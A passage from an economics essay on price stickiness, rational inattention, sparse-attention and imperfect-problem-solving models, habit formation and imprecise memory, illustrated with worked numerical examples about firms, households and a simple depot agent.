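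*Consumer Price Stickiness in the Euro Area During an Inflation Surge* (Gautier, Conflitti and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller and later rise in how often prices changed, based on around 190 million price records from nine countries. Excluding energy and sales, the share of prices that changed each month averaged 8.2% before 2020 and 12% in 2022, and peaked at 15.7% in January 2023. By the end of 2024 it was close to its old level, although service prices were still changing more often than before. Increases made up 82% of price changes in 2022, compared with two thirds before 2020, but the size of individual increases and cuts barely changed.

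Gautier and colleagues also estimated the gap between each price and the one the firm would have chosen without adjustment costs. The larger the gap in either direction, the more likely the firm was to change the price, in every country and most sectors. This tests the theory more directly than the monthly shares do, though it relies on estimates of the best price, which nobody observes. The frequency of price changes rose more for products with a larger share of imported energy in their costs. Using a model of the whole economy, they found that inflation would have peaked almost one percentage point lower if firms had kept changing prices as rarely as before.

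*Large Shocks Travel Fast* (Cavallo, Lippi and Miyahara, 2024) sets up a state-dependent model with data from before the 2022 energy shocks, and the model produces the kind of jump in price changes that followed them. The paper reports that time-dependent models miss this jump. *What does new micro price evidence tell us about inflation dynamics* (Dedola, Henkel and colleagues, 2024) also concludes from European price records that firms change prices more often after large shocks. *Inflation and price flexibility* (2025) finds that in British data, inflation fades twice as fast when prices are flexible.

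Simple threshold models nevertheless have trouble with the details. The first row of the table above, with a threshold of 9.5% and a wait of about eleven months, resembles US pricing before the pandemic. This is a weak test of the model, because someone free to choose both the menu cost and the volatility can match almost any frequency and size of change. The model also implies that every price change is the same size, whereas in older US data changes averaged around 10% and many were 5% or less. The version with review costs does better because a firm that looks only occasionally finds gaps of many sizes.

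A bigger problem is that the standard menu-cost model failed to predict how firms changed prices during the surge itself. When Montag and Villar fitted the model to pre-pandemic data, it predicted that the monthly share of prices that changed would rise by a few percentage points, but it rose by more than ten. A similar model had matched the high inflation of the late 1970s and 1980s fairly well. The model also predicted fewer price cuts, but they became slightly more common. The spread of price changes should have narrowed as most firms moved in the same direction, but it didn't.

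Montag and Villar matched the average frequency of price changes after the pandemic by giving the model smaller menu costs and larger shocks to individual firms. The threshold formula suggests why they needed both. If we ignore the upward trend in prices, price changes can become twice as frequent without getting larger only if the variance of costs doubles and the menu cost halves. Larger shocks are plausible in a period of broken supply chains and expensive energy, but it is less clear why changing a price should have become cheaper. High inflation may have led firms to watch their costs more closely, which the model can't represent because its firms always know their gap. Even the refitted model did not reproduce how much the frequency rose and fell within the period.

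*State- and time-dependent pricing* (Bunn, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked more than 4,200 British firms whether they mostly change prices in response to events or at fixed intervals. Since 2023, 54% have chosen events. The share was 58% in early 2023, when these firms' prices were rising by nearly 8% a year, and about 50% two years later. For 2019 it was 44%, but firms gave that answer from memory in 2025. If they remembered accurately, some firms changed the rule they use to decide when to change prices, which neither type of model allows for.

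Firms that change prices in response to events raised them faster in 2022 and 2023 than firms with fixed schedules, and slowed down sooner afterwards. Bunn and colleagues also asked firms how they would respond to hypothetical cost increases of different sizes. The firms that respond to events said they would pass on more of the cost within a year, but only when the increase was large. After shocks to oil and gas supply, the firms with fixed schedules caught up in about six quarters.

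Fixed schedules are most common in services, where the main cost is often wages that change once a year. A firm with such costs loses little by reviewing its prices once a year, as long as nothing unusual happens in between.

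## How does a limited agent decide what to notice?

In Alvarez and colleagues' model, a manager who pays for a review learns the exact gap between the current price and the best one, then learns nothing more until the next review. Real managers can vary how much attention they give to different information. They can glance at a cost report or study it, and they can follow the shop's own costs closely while ignoring the inflation rate.

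In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) assumes that facts are freely available but that taking them in uses up scarce attention. Sims borrows a measure of information from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and supposes that an agent's actions can respond to the world only through a channel of limited capacity, like a telegraph line that carries only so many symbols an hour. Such a limit can make behaviour sluggish in much the same way as an adjustment cost.

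An agent with limited attention will make mistakes, but it can partly choose which ones. Someone whose bank charges high fees for overdrafts might check carefully whether the balance is negative and hardly notice whether it is $2,100 or $2,300. Near-rationality only limits how much an agent loses from its mistakes, whereas Sims's theory of rational inattention predicts what kinds of mistakes it will make.

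### Putting a price on attention

Shannon's measure of uncertainty is entropy. To calculate it, multiply each outcome's probability by the logarithm of that probability, add up the results and reverse the sign:

H = −Σ p × ln p

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If an agent thinks a depot is equally likely to be open or closed, its entropy is 0.693 nats, as it would be for any yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Its entropy is 0.325 nats if it is 90% sure and zero if it is certain.

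Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another. If an agent is undecided about the depot and receives a report that is right nine times in ten, its entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, so the mutual information is 0.368 nats.

Each nat of information reduces the agent's payoff by an information cost of λ. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) interprets λ as the value that a manager's attention would have in other tasks. Sims's 2003 model instead set a fixed limit on information. Both versions lead to the same form of behaviour for a single decision, and most later work uses the information cost.

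Let x be the state of the world, y the agent's action and U(y, x) the utility of that action in that state. The agent begins with a prior, which is its set of beliefs about x before it pays any attention. It then chooses how likely it will be to take each action in each state, so as to maximize

average of U(y, x) − λ × I(y; x)

where I(y; x) is the mutual information between its actions and the state. An agent that acts the same way in every state learns nothing and pays nothing. To match its actions to the state more closely, it has to buy more information.

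The formula omits the news the agent receives because the agent's actions already reflect what it needed to know. The agent never benefits from distinguishing two pieces of news that would lead to the same action. For example, a firm choosing the cheaper of two carriers needs to know which one is cheaper, but not by how much.

### Tracking a quantity that varies

The problem has a simple solution when the best action x follows a bell curve with variance σ² and the agent loses (y − x)² for missing it. Let v be the variance that remains in the agent's beliefs after it has paid attention. The agent does best to act on its best guess of x, so its average loss is v. Reducing the variance of a bell curve from σ² to v takes ½ ln(σ²/v) nats, so the agent minimizes

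v + (λ/2) × ln(σ²/v)

The slope with respect to v is 1 − λ/(2v), which is zero at v = λ/2. The agent therefore attends until the remaining variance falls to λ/2, and it does not attend at all if σ² is already λ/2 or less.

Suppose λ is 2, so that the remaining variance is 1. The agent ignores any quantity with a variance of 1 or less and always takes the action that is best on average. If the variance is 4, the agent learns enough to remove three quarters of it. Its action then moves by only 0.75 on average for each unit that x moves, with some variation because its information is noisy. Learning this takes 0.69 nats, which adds 1.39 to the remaining variance of 1 for a total loss of 2.39, compared with 4 if the agent ignored x.

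If the variance rises to 16, the weight rises to 0.94 and the remaining variance is still 1. A shop that pays a menu cost does best to tolerate larger errors when its costs become more volatile. An agent in this model instead gives more attention to a quantity that becomes more volatile, and its errors grow only if it had been ignoring that quantity.

In *Rational Inattention*, a later research agenda, Sims pointed out that agents with quadratic losses should end up with normally distributed uncertainty, but that economists had often assumed this distribution when losses were not quadratic.

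Attention can also explain why prices change often while inflation responds slowly to events such as a change in interest rates. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2023), in *Rational Inattention*, a review of the theory, describe a firm whose best price depends on its own conditions and those of the whole economy. Suppose the best price is the sum of the two, and the variance is 4 for the firm's conditions and 1 for the economy's. With λ at 2, the firm responds to its own news with a weight of 0.75 and ignores news about the economy.

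This result depends on the assumption that the firm must follow the two kinds of news separately. If the firm could look directly at their sum, which has a variance of 5, it would respond to both with a weight of 0.8. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's original model rules this out. According to the review, the results are similar when firms instead watch figures such as their sales and wage bill, because these depend more on the firm's own conditions.

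### Choosing between options

Many decisions are choices from a list. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, found that the probability of choosing option i when the options' actual payoffs are v₁, v₂ and so on is

P(i) = p_i × exp(v_i/λ) / Σ p_j × exp(v_j/λ)

Here p_i is the option's overall probability, meaning how often the agent would choose it on average across all the states it considers possible. Overall probabilities are part of the solution and depend on the agent's prior and on λ, but not on which state has occurred.

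If all the options look alike beforehand, their overall probabilities p_i are equal and cancel out. This leaves the logit formula, the standard statistical model of choice, which is the same as the depot agent's softmax rule with λ as the temperature. If the options don't all look alike beforehand, the agent behaves as if each option's payoff included a bonus of λ × ln p_i, which favours options that looked good in advance.

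Suppose a buyer with a λ of 1 has a usual supplier. A rival is either better by 1 or worse by 1, and the buyer thinks there is a 31.5% chance that it is better. Solving the problem gives the usual supplier an overall probability of 0.9 and the rival 0.1. When the rival really is better, the buyer chooses it with probability

0.1 × e / (0.1 × e + 0.9) ≈ 0.23

If the buyer had thought the two outcomes equally likely, it would have chosen the better rival 73% of the time. The figure is lower because the buyer needs more evidence to overturn its first impression than to confirm it, not because it likes the usual supplier. This need for extra evidence gives the rival a starting handicap of ln 9, or about 2.2.

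With these payoffs, the buyer stops gathering information once it is 73% sure which supplier is better, whatever it believed at the start. It begins 68.5% sure of the usual supplier, so weak evidence for that supplier is enough to settle the choice. Only strong evidence would make it 73% sure of the rival, and the buyer seldom runs a search that turns up evidence that strong.

### Options that never get a look

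If the buyer thinks there is less than a 27% chance that the rival is better, no amount of information is worth the attention it would take, so the buyer never looks. The rival's overall probability of being chosen is then zero, and because the formula multiplies by that probability, the buyer will not choose the rival however good it has become. Maćkowiak and colleagues' review describes a similar case, in which an employer that thinks poorly enough of a group of applicants rejects them without studying their applications.

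*Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* (Kristensen and Zhu, 2026) notes that the model is attractive for markets where people never choose some of the products on offer, because it can give an option zero chance of being chosen. The standard logit model gives every option at least a small chance. Allowing zero probabilities also makes the model relevant to outdated valuations. Suppose the rival improves until it is always better, but the buyer still believes there is only a 25% chance that it is better. The buyer now loses 1 on every purchase, and its best policy, given its beliefs, is to gather no information that could correct them.

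Adding a third option can make an agent choose one it previously ignored. In an example from Matějka and McKay, one option pays 1 in a rare state and 0 otherwise, and another always pays a half. If that state is rare enough, the agent takes the safe half without checking the state. A third option pays a large sum in the common state and loses the same sum in the rare one. Once it is available, the agent has to check the state before risking that loss. If it finds that it is in the rare state, it might as well take the option that pays 1, which it never chose before. In models where people simply have random tastes, a new option can never make an old one more popular.

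*Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems*, by Jung, Kim and colleagues, shows that agents with limited capacity to process information may repeat a few separate actions even when they could choose from a continuous range. A shop that could charge any price might alternate between a regular price and a sale price, and so ignore small changes in its costs.

### Staying with yesterday's choice

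An agent that decides repeatedly can reuse what it learned last time. *Rational Inattention Dynamics* (Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, 2017) solves the problem of what such an agent should notice, for a wide range of payoffs and ways the world can change. The agent behaves as if it first set a default rule, then saw the current state and incurred a penalty for departing from the default. The rule gives the probability of each action based on the agent's past actions and any news it gets without using attention, but not on the current state.

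When λ is 1, this virtual cost equals −ln q, where q is the action's default probability. If the default probabilities are 95% for repeating last month's action and 5% for switching, the virtual cost is about 0.05 for repeating and 3.0 for switching. The agent seems to face a cost of switching, but its only actual cost is for learning whether it should switch.

Steiner and colleagues show how this can look like a status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. In their example, an agent chooses twice between two actions and earns 1 each time its action matches the state. The two states are equally likely at first, and the state has a small chance of changing between the choices. If that chance is below about 16%, the agent gathers information only before the first choice and always repeats its action.

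Suppose the chance of a change is 10%. Information gathered at the start will be useful twice, so the agent learns enough to be right 86% of the time, compared with 73% if it had only one choice to make. By the second choice, the possible change has reduced its confidence to 79%. This is still above 73%, the level beyond which more information is not worth gathering for a single choice, so the agent does not look again. Its belief is out of date in the sense that it includes no information about what has happened since, but the agent is following the best policy available to it. If the second state were unrelated to the first, this agent would switch half the time, whereas an agent with a real dislike of switching would still be reluctant to switch.

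For the same reason, the agent responds to shocks gradually over time. Suppose the best action moves by a random step each month and the agent's loss is the square of its error. According to Maćkowiak and colleagues, the agent should then act as if it saw the current best action with some noise, and move its action part of the way towards what it saw. If λ is 2 and the monthly steps have a variance of 0.5, an agent that doesn't discount the future moves halfway. After a permanent change in conditions, it has made, on average, half of the adjustment after one month, three quarters after two and seven eighths after three.

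The depot agent in Q-learning also closed a fixed fraction of the gap at each update, but its learning rate was given. Here the fraction depends on what the agent expects. If the variance of the steps were 2, the agent would close 73% of the gap each month, because it would pay more attention to a less stable world.

Free information doesn't always help the agent choose well. Steiner and colleagues let their agent see its payoff after each choice, which reveals something about the state. Because the agent expects this information, it gathers less of its own, and in their example its choices match the state less often. It is still better off overall, because it saves more by gathering less information than it loses through worse choices.

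### The same data and different forecasts

Economists often study repeated choices with a dynamic logit model, in which people know the state but have random tastes that the economist can't see. John Rust used one in 1987 to study when a bus company replaces its engines. An agent that follows Steiner and colleagues' model produces data that a dynamic logit fits equally well, but the economist's estimate of an action's cost will include its virtual cost.

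The virtual cost changes when conditions change. If engines become more expensive, the company replaces them less often and also has less reason to check whether a bus needs a new one. Steiner and colleagues therefore argue that if information is costly, Rust's method underestimates how sensitive demand is to price because it treats the virtual cost as fixed. They make the same point about a study of migration that found surprisingly large moving costs. Part of those costs may reflect the effort of learning about wages elsewhere, in which case a moving subsidy would have a larger effect than the study suggests.

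The buyer with two suppliers shows how large the difference can be. An economist who recorded many of its choices and knew when the rival was better could fit those choices perfectly with a logit model that has a switching cost of 2.2. Suppose that the rival then becomes slightly cheaper or more expensive, and the buyer knows this without using any attention.

| Change in the rival's value | Rival's share, fitted logit | Rival's share, inattentive buyer |
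|---|---|---|
| 0.2 lower | 8.5% | 0% |
| No change | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2 higher | 11.7% | 27.7% |

The logit model keeps the switching cost at 2.2 in every row. A cheaper rival is worth investigating more thoroughly, so the handicap shrinks, but if the rival becomes more expensive, the buyer stops investigating it. In principle an economist can separate virtual costs from real ones, because virtual costs follow directly from how often the agent takes each action.

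### Does the theory ask too much of the agent?

To decide what deserves attention, an agent needs prior beliefs about which things vary and by how much. Maćkowiak and colleagues argue that these beliefs don't have to be correct for the theory to apply. But a wrong prior does more damage than in other models because it distorts both what the agent looks at and how it interprets what it sees. Suppose λ is 2 and the agent believes that a quantity has a variance of 1, but the variance has risen to 16. The agent ignores the quantity, so its average squared error is 16. An agent that believed the variance was 4 would already have been watching, and the noisy information it was collecting would keep its average squared error to 1.75. Complete neglect is therefore much riskier than partial attention when conditions might have changed without the agent's knowledge.

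A more basic objection is that choosing the best way to pay attention is harder than the original decision. *Behavioral Inattention* (Gabaix, 2017) traces this worry to Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s. If thinking takes effort, so should thinking about what to think about, which could lead to an infinite regress.

Maćkowiak and colleagues defend the theory as an "as-if" model, meaning that people behave as though they had solved the problem. Someone who often makes the same kind of choice can work out a good way of paying attention once and reuse it, or learn one gradually through experience. A manager who reads hundreds of job applications a day knows which lines to look at, and a driver knows where to look for traffic signs. They concede that the theory fits new and sudden decisions less well, such as what to look at when the car in front bursts a tyre.

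This defence is reasonable for routine choices in a stable setting but weaker when conditions have just changed. If people learn their habits of attention through repetition, those habits can be out of date too, and the driver keeps looking where the signs used to be. A model that gives the agent the best attention strategy for the new conditions will then probably predict too quick a recovery.

Economists also disagree about whether entropy is the right measure of effort. Gabaix points out that it measures how hard a fact is to communicate, but is a poor measure of how hard the fact is to find. The thousandth binary digit of the square root of 17 is either 0 or 1, so reporting it takes at most one bit, but working it out takes much more effort. Entropy also implies that telling 49 balls from 51 is as easy as telling 10 from 90, but people find the first comparison harder.

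Matějka and McKay justify the entropy measure with a case in which the agent learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed cost each, so the information cost is proportional to the number of questions it expects to ask. This suits a manager who can ask a knowledgeable assistant any question, but it suits an AI agent less well if the agent is charged for every word it reads, since a long report may reduce its uncertainty very little. Maćkowiak and colleagues regard entropy as a convenient benchmark and accept that other costs fit some situations better. The exact choice formula depends on entropy, but many other measures would also lead agents to attend more closely when more is at stake.

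### Gabaix's sparse agent

In *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality*, Gabaix offers a rival theory that avoids the regress by making the attention problem easier. The agent starts with a default value for every variable, usually its average. It first decides how much attention to give each variable by solving a simplified problem with quadratic losses and no correlations. It then chooses the best action as if each variable had moved from its default toward its true value in proportion to the attention it receives. An attention of 0 leaves the variable at its default, and an attention of 1 gives it its true value.

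With the cost of attention that Gabaix recommends, the attention given to a variable is

m = 1 − κ/(b²σ²), or 0 if this is negative

where κ is the cost, σ² is the variable's variance and b is how far the best action moves when the variable moves by one unit. With κ and b at 1, the agent ignores a variance of 1 and gives a variance of 4 an attention of 0.75. These are the same weights as in the Gaussian example, except that the sparse agent's action has no noise in it. It responds to a rise of 4 with exactly 3 every time.

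The two theories differ more when several variables matter. Sims's agent can look directly at the combination it cares about, so it underreacts to every variable in the same proportion. Gabaix's agent considers the variables one at a time and ignores the minor ones. Suppose Gabaix's agent wants to know how much its real wage has risen. Given separate figures for its pay rise and inflation, it may neglect inflation, because prices usually move less than pay, and so overestimate its gain. It would not make this mistake if it received the real figure directly. Sims's agent would give the same answer in both cases. Gabaix regards this sensitivity to presentation as an advantage of his theory, because people do confuse pay rises with real gains.

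Gabaix's theory is also easier to apply, and it handles ordinary consumer choice with many goods and a budget, a problem that Gabaix says nobody had solved with entropy costs. But it makes the regress manageable by assuming that the agent already knows how much each variable varies and roughly how much it matters. If either has changed without the agent noticing, the sparse agent will drop the wrong variables, just as Sims's agent would.

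In both theories, the agent needs effort to learn about the world but none to work out the best action from what it has learned. They can explain why an agent doesn't know that a depot has closed, but not why it would know and still go there. They also don't easily explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro, in Ye's test, often didn't act on tool failures it could see until Ye told it to switch.

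## When does an agent that sees a change still not rethink?

Ilut and Valchev (2023), in *Economic Agents as Imperfect Problem Solvers*, reverse the assumptions of the attention models. Their agent sees its situation perfectly and knows its goal and how the world works, but has to spend effort to work out the best action. Similarly, a chess player can see every piece and still find it hard to work out the best move.

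This agent reconsiders its decision rule only when it doubts its current answer. It already knows about the change, so telling it does not help.

### Remembering past conclusions

Suppose the manager of a courier firm decides each morning how many vans to send out. The manager can see how many parcels there are but is unsure how many vans would be best. Thinking about it produces an estimate with some random error, and thinking harder makes the error smaller. The manager remembers each conclusion and the situation that led to it, so the next morning a first guess comes to mind without effort. Ilut and Valchev identify this guess with what psychologists call System 1, or intuitive thinking, and the effortful thinking with System 2.

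The first guess gives more weight to conclusions from similar situations. The agent assumes that the best actions in two situations have a correlation of

ρ = exp(−ψ × d²)

where d is the distance between the situations, such as the difference in the number of parcels, and ψ sets how quickly similarity fades. The correlation is 1 for identical situations and close to 0 for very different ones.

Before any thinking, the manager guesses that 10 vans are best for today's parcels, and the uncertainty about this guess has a variance of 1. After some careful thought, the manager gets a new estimate of 12 vans, with a noise variance of 0.25. The manager should move 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, of the way towards the new estimate, to 11.6 vans. The new estimate also changes the guess for a busier day whose best number has a correlation of 0.5 with today's. If that guess was 14 vans, it rises by half as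 much, to 14.8.

The remaining uncertainty is

1 − ρ² / (1 + 0.25)

which is 0.2 for another day like today and 0.8 for the busier day.

### When thinking starts

The agent weighs the expected squared error of its action against a penalty proportional to the information that thinking produces. Sims's agent makes the same calculation when it tracks a varying quantity, except that here the unknown is the best action. The agent thinks only if its uncertainty about the best action is above a threshold κ, and stops when the uncertainty falls to κ. The threshold is higher when the problem is harder or the agent's time is worth more.

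If κ is 0.5, the manager reuses the old answer on a day like today and thinks again on the busier day, giving the new conclusion a weight of 1 − 0.5/0.8, or 0.375. A manager with this threshold would not have done the earlier thinking so carefully, so the example assumes it happened in a quiet week, when κ was 0.2.

Past thinking can also make the manager confident about a new situation. Suppose the manager has thought equally carefully about two days, and a third day lies halfway between them, with a correlation of 0.9 with each. The manager's uncertainty is 0.18 for either of the original days and 0.15 for the third. An agent therefore thinks hard about a new kind of problem at first, then less, and eventually not at all as long as its situation stays within familiar limits.

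The formula for uncertainty includes the noise and the similarity but not the conclusion, so a manager who reached a badly wrong conclusion is exactly as confident as one who reached a good one. Uncertainty about a given situation never rises, because the model assumes that the best action in each situation never changes. The agent can become more uncertain only by moving to a different situation.

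So whether a change in the world makes the agent rethink depends on what the agent counts as part of its situation. Suppose roadworks slow down every trip, and the firm therefore needs three more vans for the same number of parcels. A manager who treats the roadworks as part of the situation will find the situation unfamiliar and think again. A manager who considers only the number of parcels will stay confident in the old answer, even after seeing the roadworks.

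### Learning traps

Ilut and Valchev show that an agent can fall into a learning trap, in which it never reconsiders a wrong rule because following the rule keeps it in familiar situations. The trap requires that the agent's uncertainty in its usual situation is below κ and that its rule brings it back to that situation after small disturbances.

The main example is a household that earns a fluctuating wage, receives interest on its savings and cannot borrow. The household knows exactly how much money it has but is unsure how much to spend. At any level of wealth, some amount of spending would keep its wealth constant on average. If the interest rate is 4%, this break-even amount rises by about 3.8 cents for each extra dollar the household has.

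Some households conclude that they should spend more than the break-even amount even when they have little money. Their savings shrink to zero, and the borrowing limit keeps them there. Every payday looks like the one before, so the households remain confident in their rule and stay poor. Economists call them hand-to-mouth.

Other households end up with savings but spend too much of each windfall. Suppose a household's wealth tends to settle at $20,000, and it spends 20 cents of each extra dollar. If it receives an unexpected $1,000, it spends $200 in the first year and earns interest on the rest, which leaves $832. After four years, less than half of the windfall is left. If its wealth falls, it spends less and rebuilds its savings in the same way. Had it spent only 2 cents of each extra dollar, its wealth would have kept growing to unfamiliar levels, where the household would have rethought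 its spending. Only a rule that responds strongly to windfalls can keep wealth stable away from the borrowing limit.

In this second kind of trap, the household's spending changes with its income every year, but its spending rule stays the same. An observer who looked for outdated rules by searching for unchanging behaviour would miss this one.

These households' initial beliefs are centred on the correct rule, and their thinking is right on average. But an error that moves a household to an unfamiliar level of wealth makes it think again, while an error that keeps its wealth about the same can last for decades. If spending had no effect on wealth, errors would not be filtered in this way, and they would cancel out on average across households.

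### How well the traps fit spending data

In Ilut and Valchev's simulated economy of these households, 71% were in a learning trap in any year. Those in a trap had a 0.8% chance of leaving it within a year, and those outside had a 6.9% chance of entering one. The 71% depends partly on an assumption that each household is replaced, after 50 years on average, by a new one with no memory of past conclusions. Without these replacements, the same rates would put about 90% of households in a trap.

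The table compares the simulation with US data and with a version of the model in which every household knows the best rule.

| Measure | Data | Households that must think | Households that know the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share living hand-to-mouth | 23% | 22% | 0.7% |
| Extra growth in their spending over two years | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Average share of a windfall spent | 20–60% | 30% | 5% |
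| Share spent by the richest fifth | 10–20% | 15% | 4% |
| Fall in spending when benefits run out | 10.7% | 9.8% | 0.01% |

Ilut and Valchev chose the cost of thinking to match the 15% in the fourth row, so that row doesn't test the model. They did not fit the model to the figures for poor households, so its match to those figures is more impressive. In the second row, hand-to-mouth households in the data hardly save their way out of poverty, although they would if they were only temporarily short of money. But a low savings target could also come from caring little about the future, and these figures can't distinguish this from a learning trap.

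The last row is the clearest case of seeing a change and not rethinking. Unemployed people know their benefits will end, yet many don't save for it and have to cut their spending sharply when the money stops. In the model, a household's situation consists only of the money it has now, so the household meets nothing unfamiliar until its income falls. The modellers chose this definition. Including an approaching deadline in the situation could prompt the household to think earlier, just as a one-off government payment makes households reconsider their spending in another of Ilut and Valchev's simulations.

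The results on windfalls help distinguish this theory from rational inattention. Households that notice their income imperfectly usually respond too little to changes in it, while households in the second kind of trap see every change and respond too much.

### Learning from rewards as well

The 2023 model leaves out learning from results. A household can't easily judge a savings rule by how much it enjoyed this year's spending, because the rule affects every later year too. In their 2024 paper, Ilut and Valchev add such learning by combining deliberation with Q-learning. Barberis and Jin combine similar systems in a model of investors, but Ilut and Valchev's agent also decides how much to think.

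Learning from experience takes no effort in the new model. The reward from an action tells the agent the difference between that action's value and the discounted value of what it can do next. The agent is uncertain about both, so it has to decide which belief to revise. Let V₁ be the variance of its beliefs about the action's value, V₂ the variance for the best next action, and γ the discount factor. If the two beliefs are unrelated, the weight on experience is

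V₁ / (V₁ + γ² × V₂)

With γ at 0.9, the weight is 0.55 if both variances are 1. It rises to 0.93 if the agent knows the next situation well, with V₂ at 0.1. If the agent instead knows the action well but not the next situation, the weight drops to 0.11, because the agent attributes most of the surprise to the next situation. In ordinary Q-learning, the programmer chooses a learning rate, such as the depot agent's 0.1. Here the rate depends on what the agent is unsure about. One reward can also change the values of similar actions.

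The agent then decides whether to deliberate about the remaining uncertainty. When both variances start at 1, experience reduces the uncertainty about the action to 0.45. An agent with a threshold of 0.25 would then think and give its new conclusion a weight of 0.44. If it already knew the next situation well, experience alone would reduce the uncertainty to 0.07, below the threshold, and it wouldn't think at all. Daw and colleagues also proposed that the brain relies on whichever system, planning or habit, is more certain, but they treated the two as separate estimates, whereas this agent combines them in one set of beliefs.

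The agent also experiments more when it is uncertain, because it chooses by the softmax rule with a temperature that is higher in situations it understands poorly. Thinking helps partly by letting the agent stick more closely to the action it believes is best.

Unlike in the 2023 model, the agent can check its reasoning against rewards, but this check is weakest where the agent is most confident. A confident agent rarely tries other actions, and it learns little from the rewards of the action it keeps choosing. The model also assumes that the true values never change, so more experience only makes the agent more confident. Ilut and Valchev have not yet fitted their framework to data, and they plan to apply it to household saving.

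### Habits that end with a surprise

The economists Peter Landry, Ryan Webb and Colin Camerer developed a related theory called neural autopilot. In the talk *A Neurally-Inspired Model of Habit and its Empirical Implications*, Camerer explained that a person forms a habit when the prediction errors from a choice shrink towards zero. The brain keeps an average of the size of these errors, ignoring whether they are good or bad. If the average rises above a threshold, the person stops following the habit and works out the best choice.

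This rule can catch a sudden change at the depot but miss a gradual one. Suppose the average moves 30% of the way towards each new error, the threshold is 1 and a visit normally yields a reward of 10. If the depot closes, the first visit produces an error of 10, the average jumps to 3 and the agent rethinks at once. Suppose instead that the reward falls by 0.2 with each visit and the agent's expectation moves halfway to each new reward. The expectation follows the reward down, so the error never exceeds 0.4 and the average stays below the threshold. After 50 visits the reward is zero and the agent still hasn't rethought.

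An improvement elsewhere is also hard to catch. If a better job becomes available, the depot still pays what the agent expects, so the agent isn't surprised. *Neural autopilot and context-sensitivity of habits* (Camerer and Li, 2021) uses this kind of reasoning to predict how shoppers respond to different changes in price and quality, extending the older lever-pressing test for habits in rats.

Camerer and colleagues have applied the theory to purchases of canned tuna and to the social media site Weibo. Pakes (2023), commenting on the tuna study, noted that its model resembles rational inattention, since shoppers reconsider only after a large enough change in their usual brand or a competing one. Pakes also questioned the assumption that shoppers know the worth of every product once they reconsider, which is odd if evaluating products takes effort. It is also unclear whether a change in one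 rival should make a shopper re-evaluate all the brands or only that one. Some people may also buy the same tuna every week because they like it.

The theory also leaves out places and situations, which are known to cue habits. Camerer (2024) described including such cues in the model as "important unfinished business". Ilut and Valchev's theory is strongest on this point.

### Does novelty make people think again?

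Ilut and Valchev collect evidence from several fields that unfamiliar situations lead people to reconsider. Firms that adopt a new technology think hard about how to use it, soon settle into routines, and revise them only after a shock such as a machine breakdown. People who move house often change how they travel, how much energy they use and how much television they watch. Loan officers who receive surprising information about borrowers appear to rethink how they assess them, and then make better decisions.

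Much of this evidence has other explanations. Moving house changes the best way to travel, so even someone without an outdated rule would probably switch. A breakdown stops production anyway, so changing a routine then is less disruptive, and a firm with a fixed cost of adjustment would behave the same way. The evidence from loan officers is more convincing because their decisions improved after a surprise that didn't obviously make change easier. Ilut and Valchev also cite experiments in which people are more likely to think analytically when their first answer doesn't feel right, which supports the idea that low confidence triggers rethinking.

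Social media provides a cleaner test of whether disruption breaks habits. Anderson and Wood (2021) found that a 2008 redesign of Facebook hindered posting only among frequent, habitual users, as one would expect if it interrupted an automatic routine. According to Neuroscience News' *From Clicks to Compulsion*, such changes slow habitual posters only briefly, until they adapt. They may adapt by learning the new layout, without reconsidering whether to post.

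Surprising rewards seem to have even less effect on strong habits. *Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use* reports that very frequent posters on Twitter kept posting regardless of how the response to their last post compared with what they usually got, while less frequent posters adjusted. An experiment with 320 people found a similar pattern in scrolling, where habitual users paid little attention to how interesting the posts were. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* also finds that people who post more often give more weight to habit and less to learning from rewards. These findings are a problem for the autopilot theory, in which a large enough error should end a habit. A few missing likes may be too small a surprise to pass the threshold, but this is hard to test unless researchers can measure the threshold separately.

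### Confident errors

In all of these models, the agent itself judges whether it needs to think. Ilut and Valchev avoid the infinite regress of thinking about whether to think by assuming that the agent's uncertainty comes to mind without deliberation, along with its first guess. This works well only if the uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that the agent's errors are on average as large as it expects.

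Suppose the courier manager is overconfident and assumes that the conclusion about today's vans has a noise variance of 0.25, when the true variance is 4. The manager still moves 0.8 of the way towards the conclusion and still believes the remaining uncertainty is 0.2. The actual average squared error is 0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 4 = 2.6, which is worse than the 1 the manager would have had without thinking. The manager never checks, because the believed uncertainty of 0.2 is below the threshold.

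Overestimating similarity has the same effect. If the manager believes the busier day has a correlation of 0.9 with today, when the true correlation is 0.5, the perceived uncertainty about that day falls from 0.8 to 0.35. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the manager applies today's lesson without rethinking, and the average squared error is 0.93. Too much doubt is a milder fault, because the agent only thinks more than it needs to.

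It is also not quite enough for an agent's confidence to be calibrated on average. A manager whose errors are as large as expected across all situations can still be badly wrong in the one that comes up every day. In Ilut and Valchev's model, households handle their information correctly and still fall into learning traps, because the households whose errors keep them in the same situation are the ones that stop thinking.

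Scheduled reviews would catch some of these errors, but only if the agent starts from scratch each time, because an agent that consults its memory first will retrieve the old answer with high confidence. A rule imposed from outside can also help. Ye's instruction may have worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not depend on the model having low confidence in its own choice, though Ye did not measure the model's confidence.

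## What errors does an efficient but imperfect memory produce?

Ilut and Valchev's agent can reach wrong conclusions but never forgets them. Sims's agent also remembers everything it has learned, and only has trouble taking in new information. *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts* (Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford, 2024) assumes the opposite. Its agent sees the present exactly, but remembering its own past conclusions takes effort, so it chooses how precisely to remember them. Its estimates keep moving with recent events, even when nothing important has changed, instead of getting stuck on an old one.

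### Remembering one number

Suppose a courier does the same job every day. Daily pay varies around a fixed average with a variance of 1. The courier doesn't know this average, only that average pay across jobs of this kind has a mean of $10 and a variance of 1. The best forecast of future pay is the courier's best estimate of the job's average.

Each day the courier recalls yesterday's estimate, somewhat blurred, and then sees today's pay exactly. The courier combines the two:

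new estimate = recalled estimate + g × (today's pay − recalled estimate)

g = V / (V + 1)
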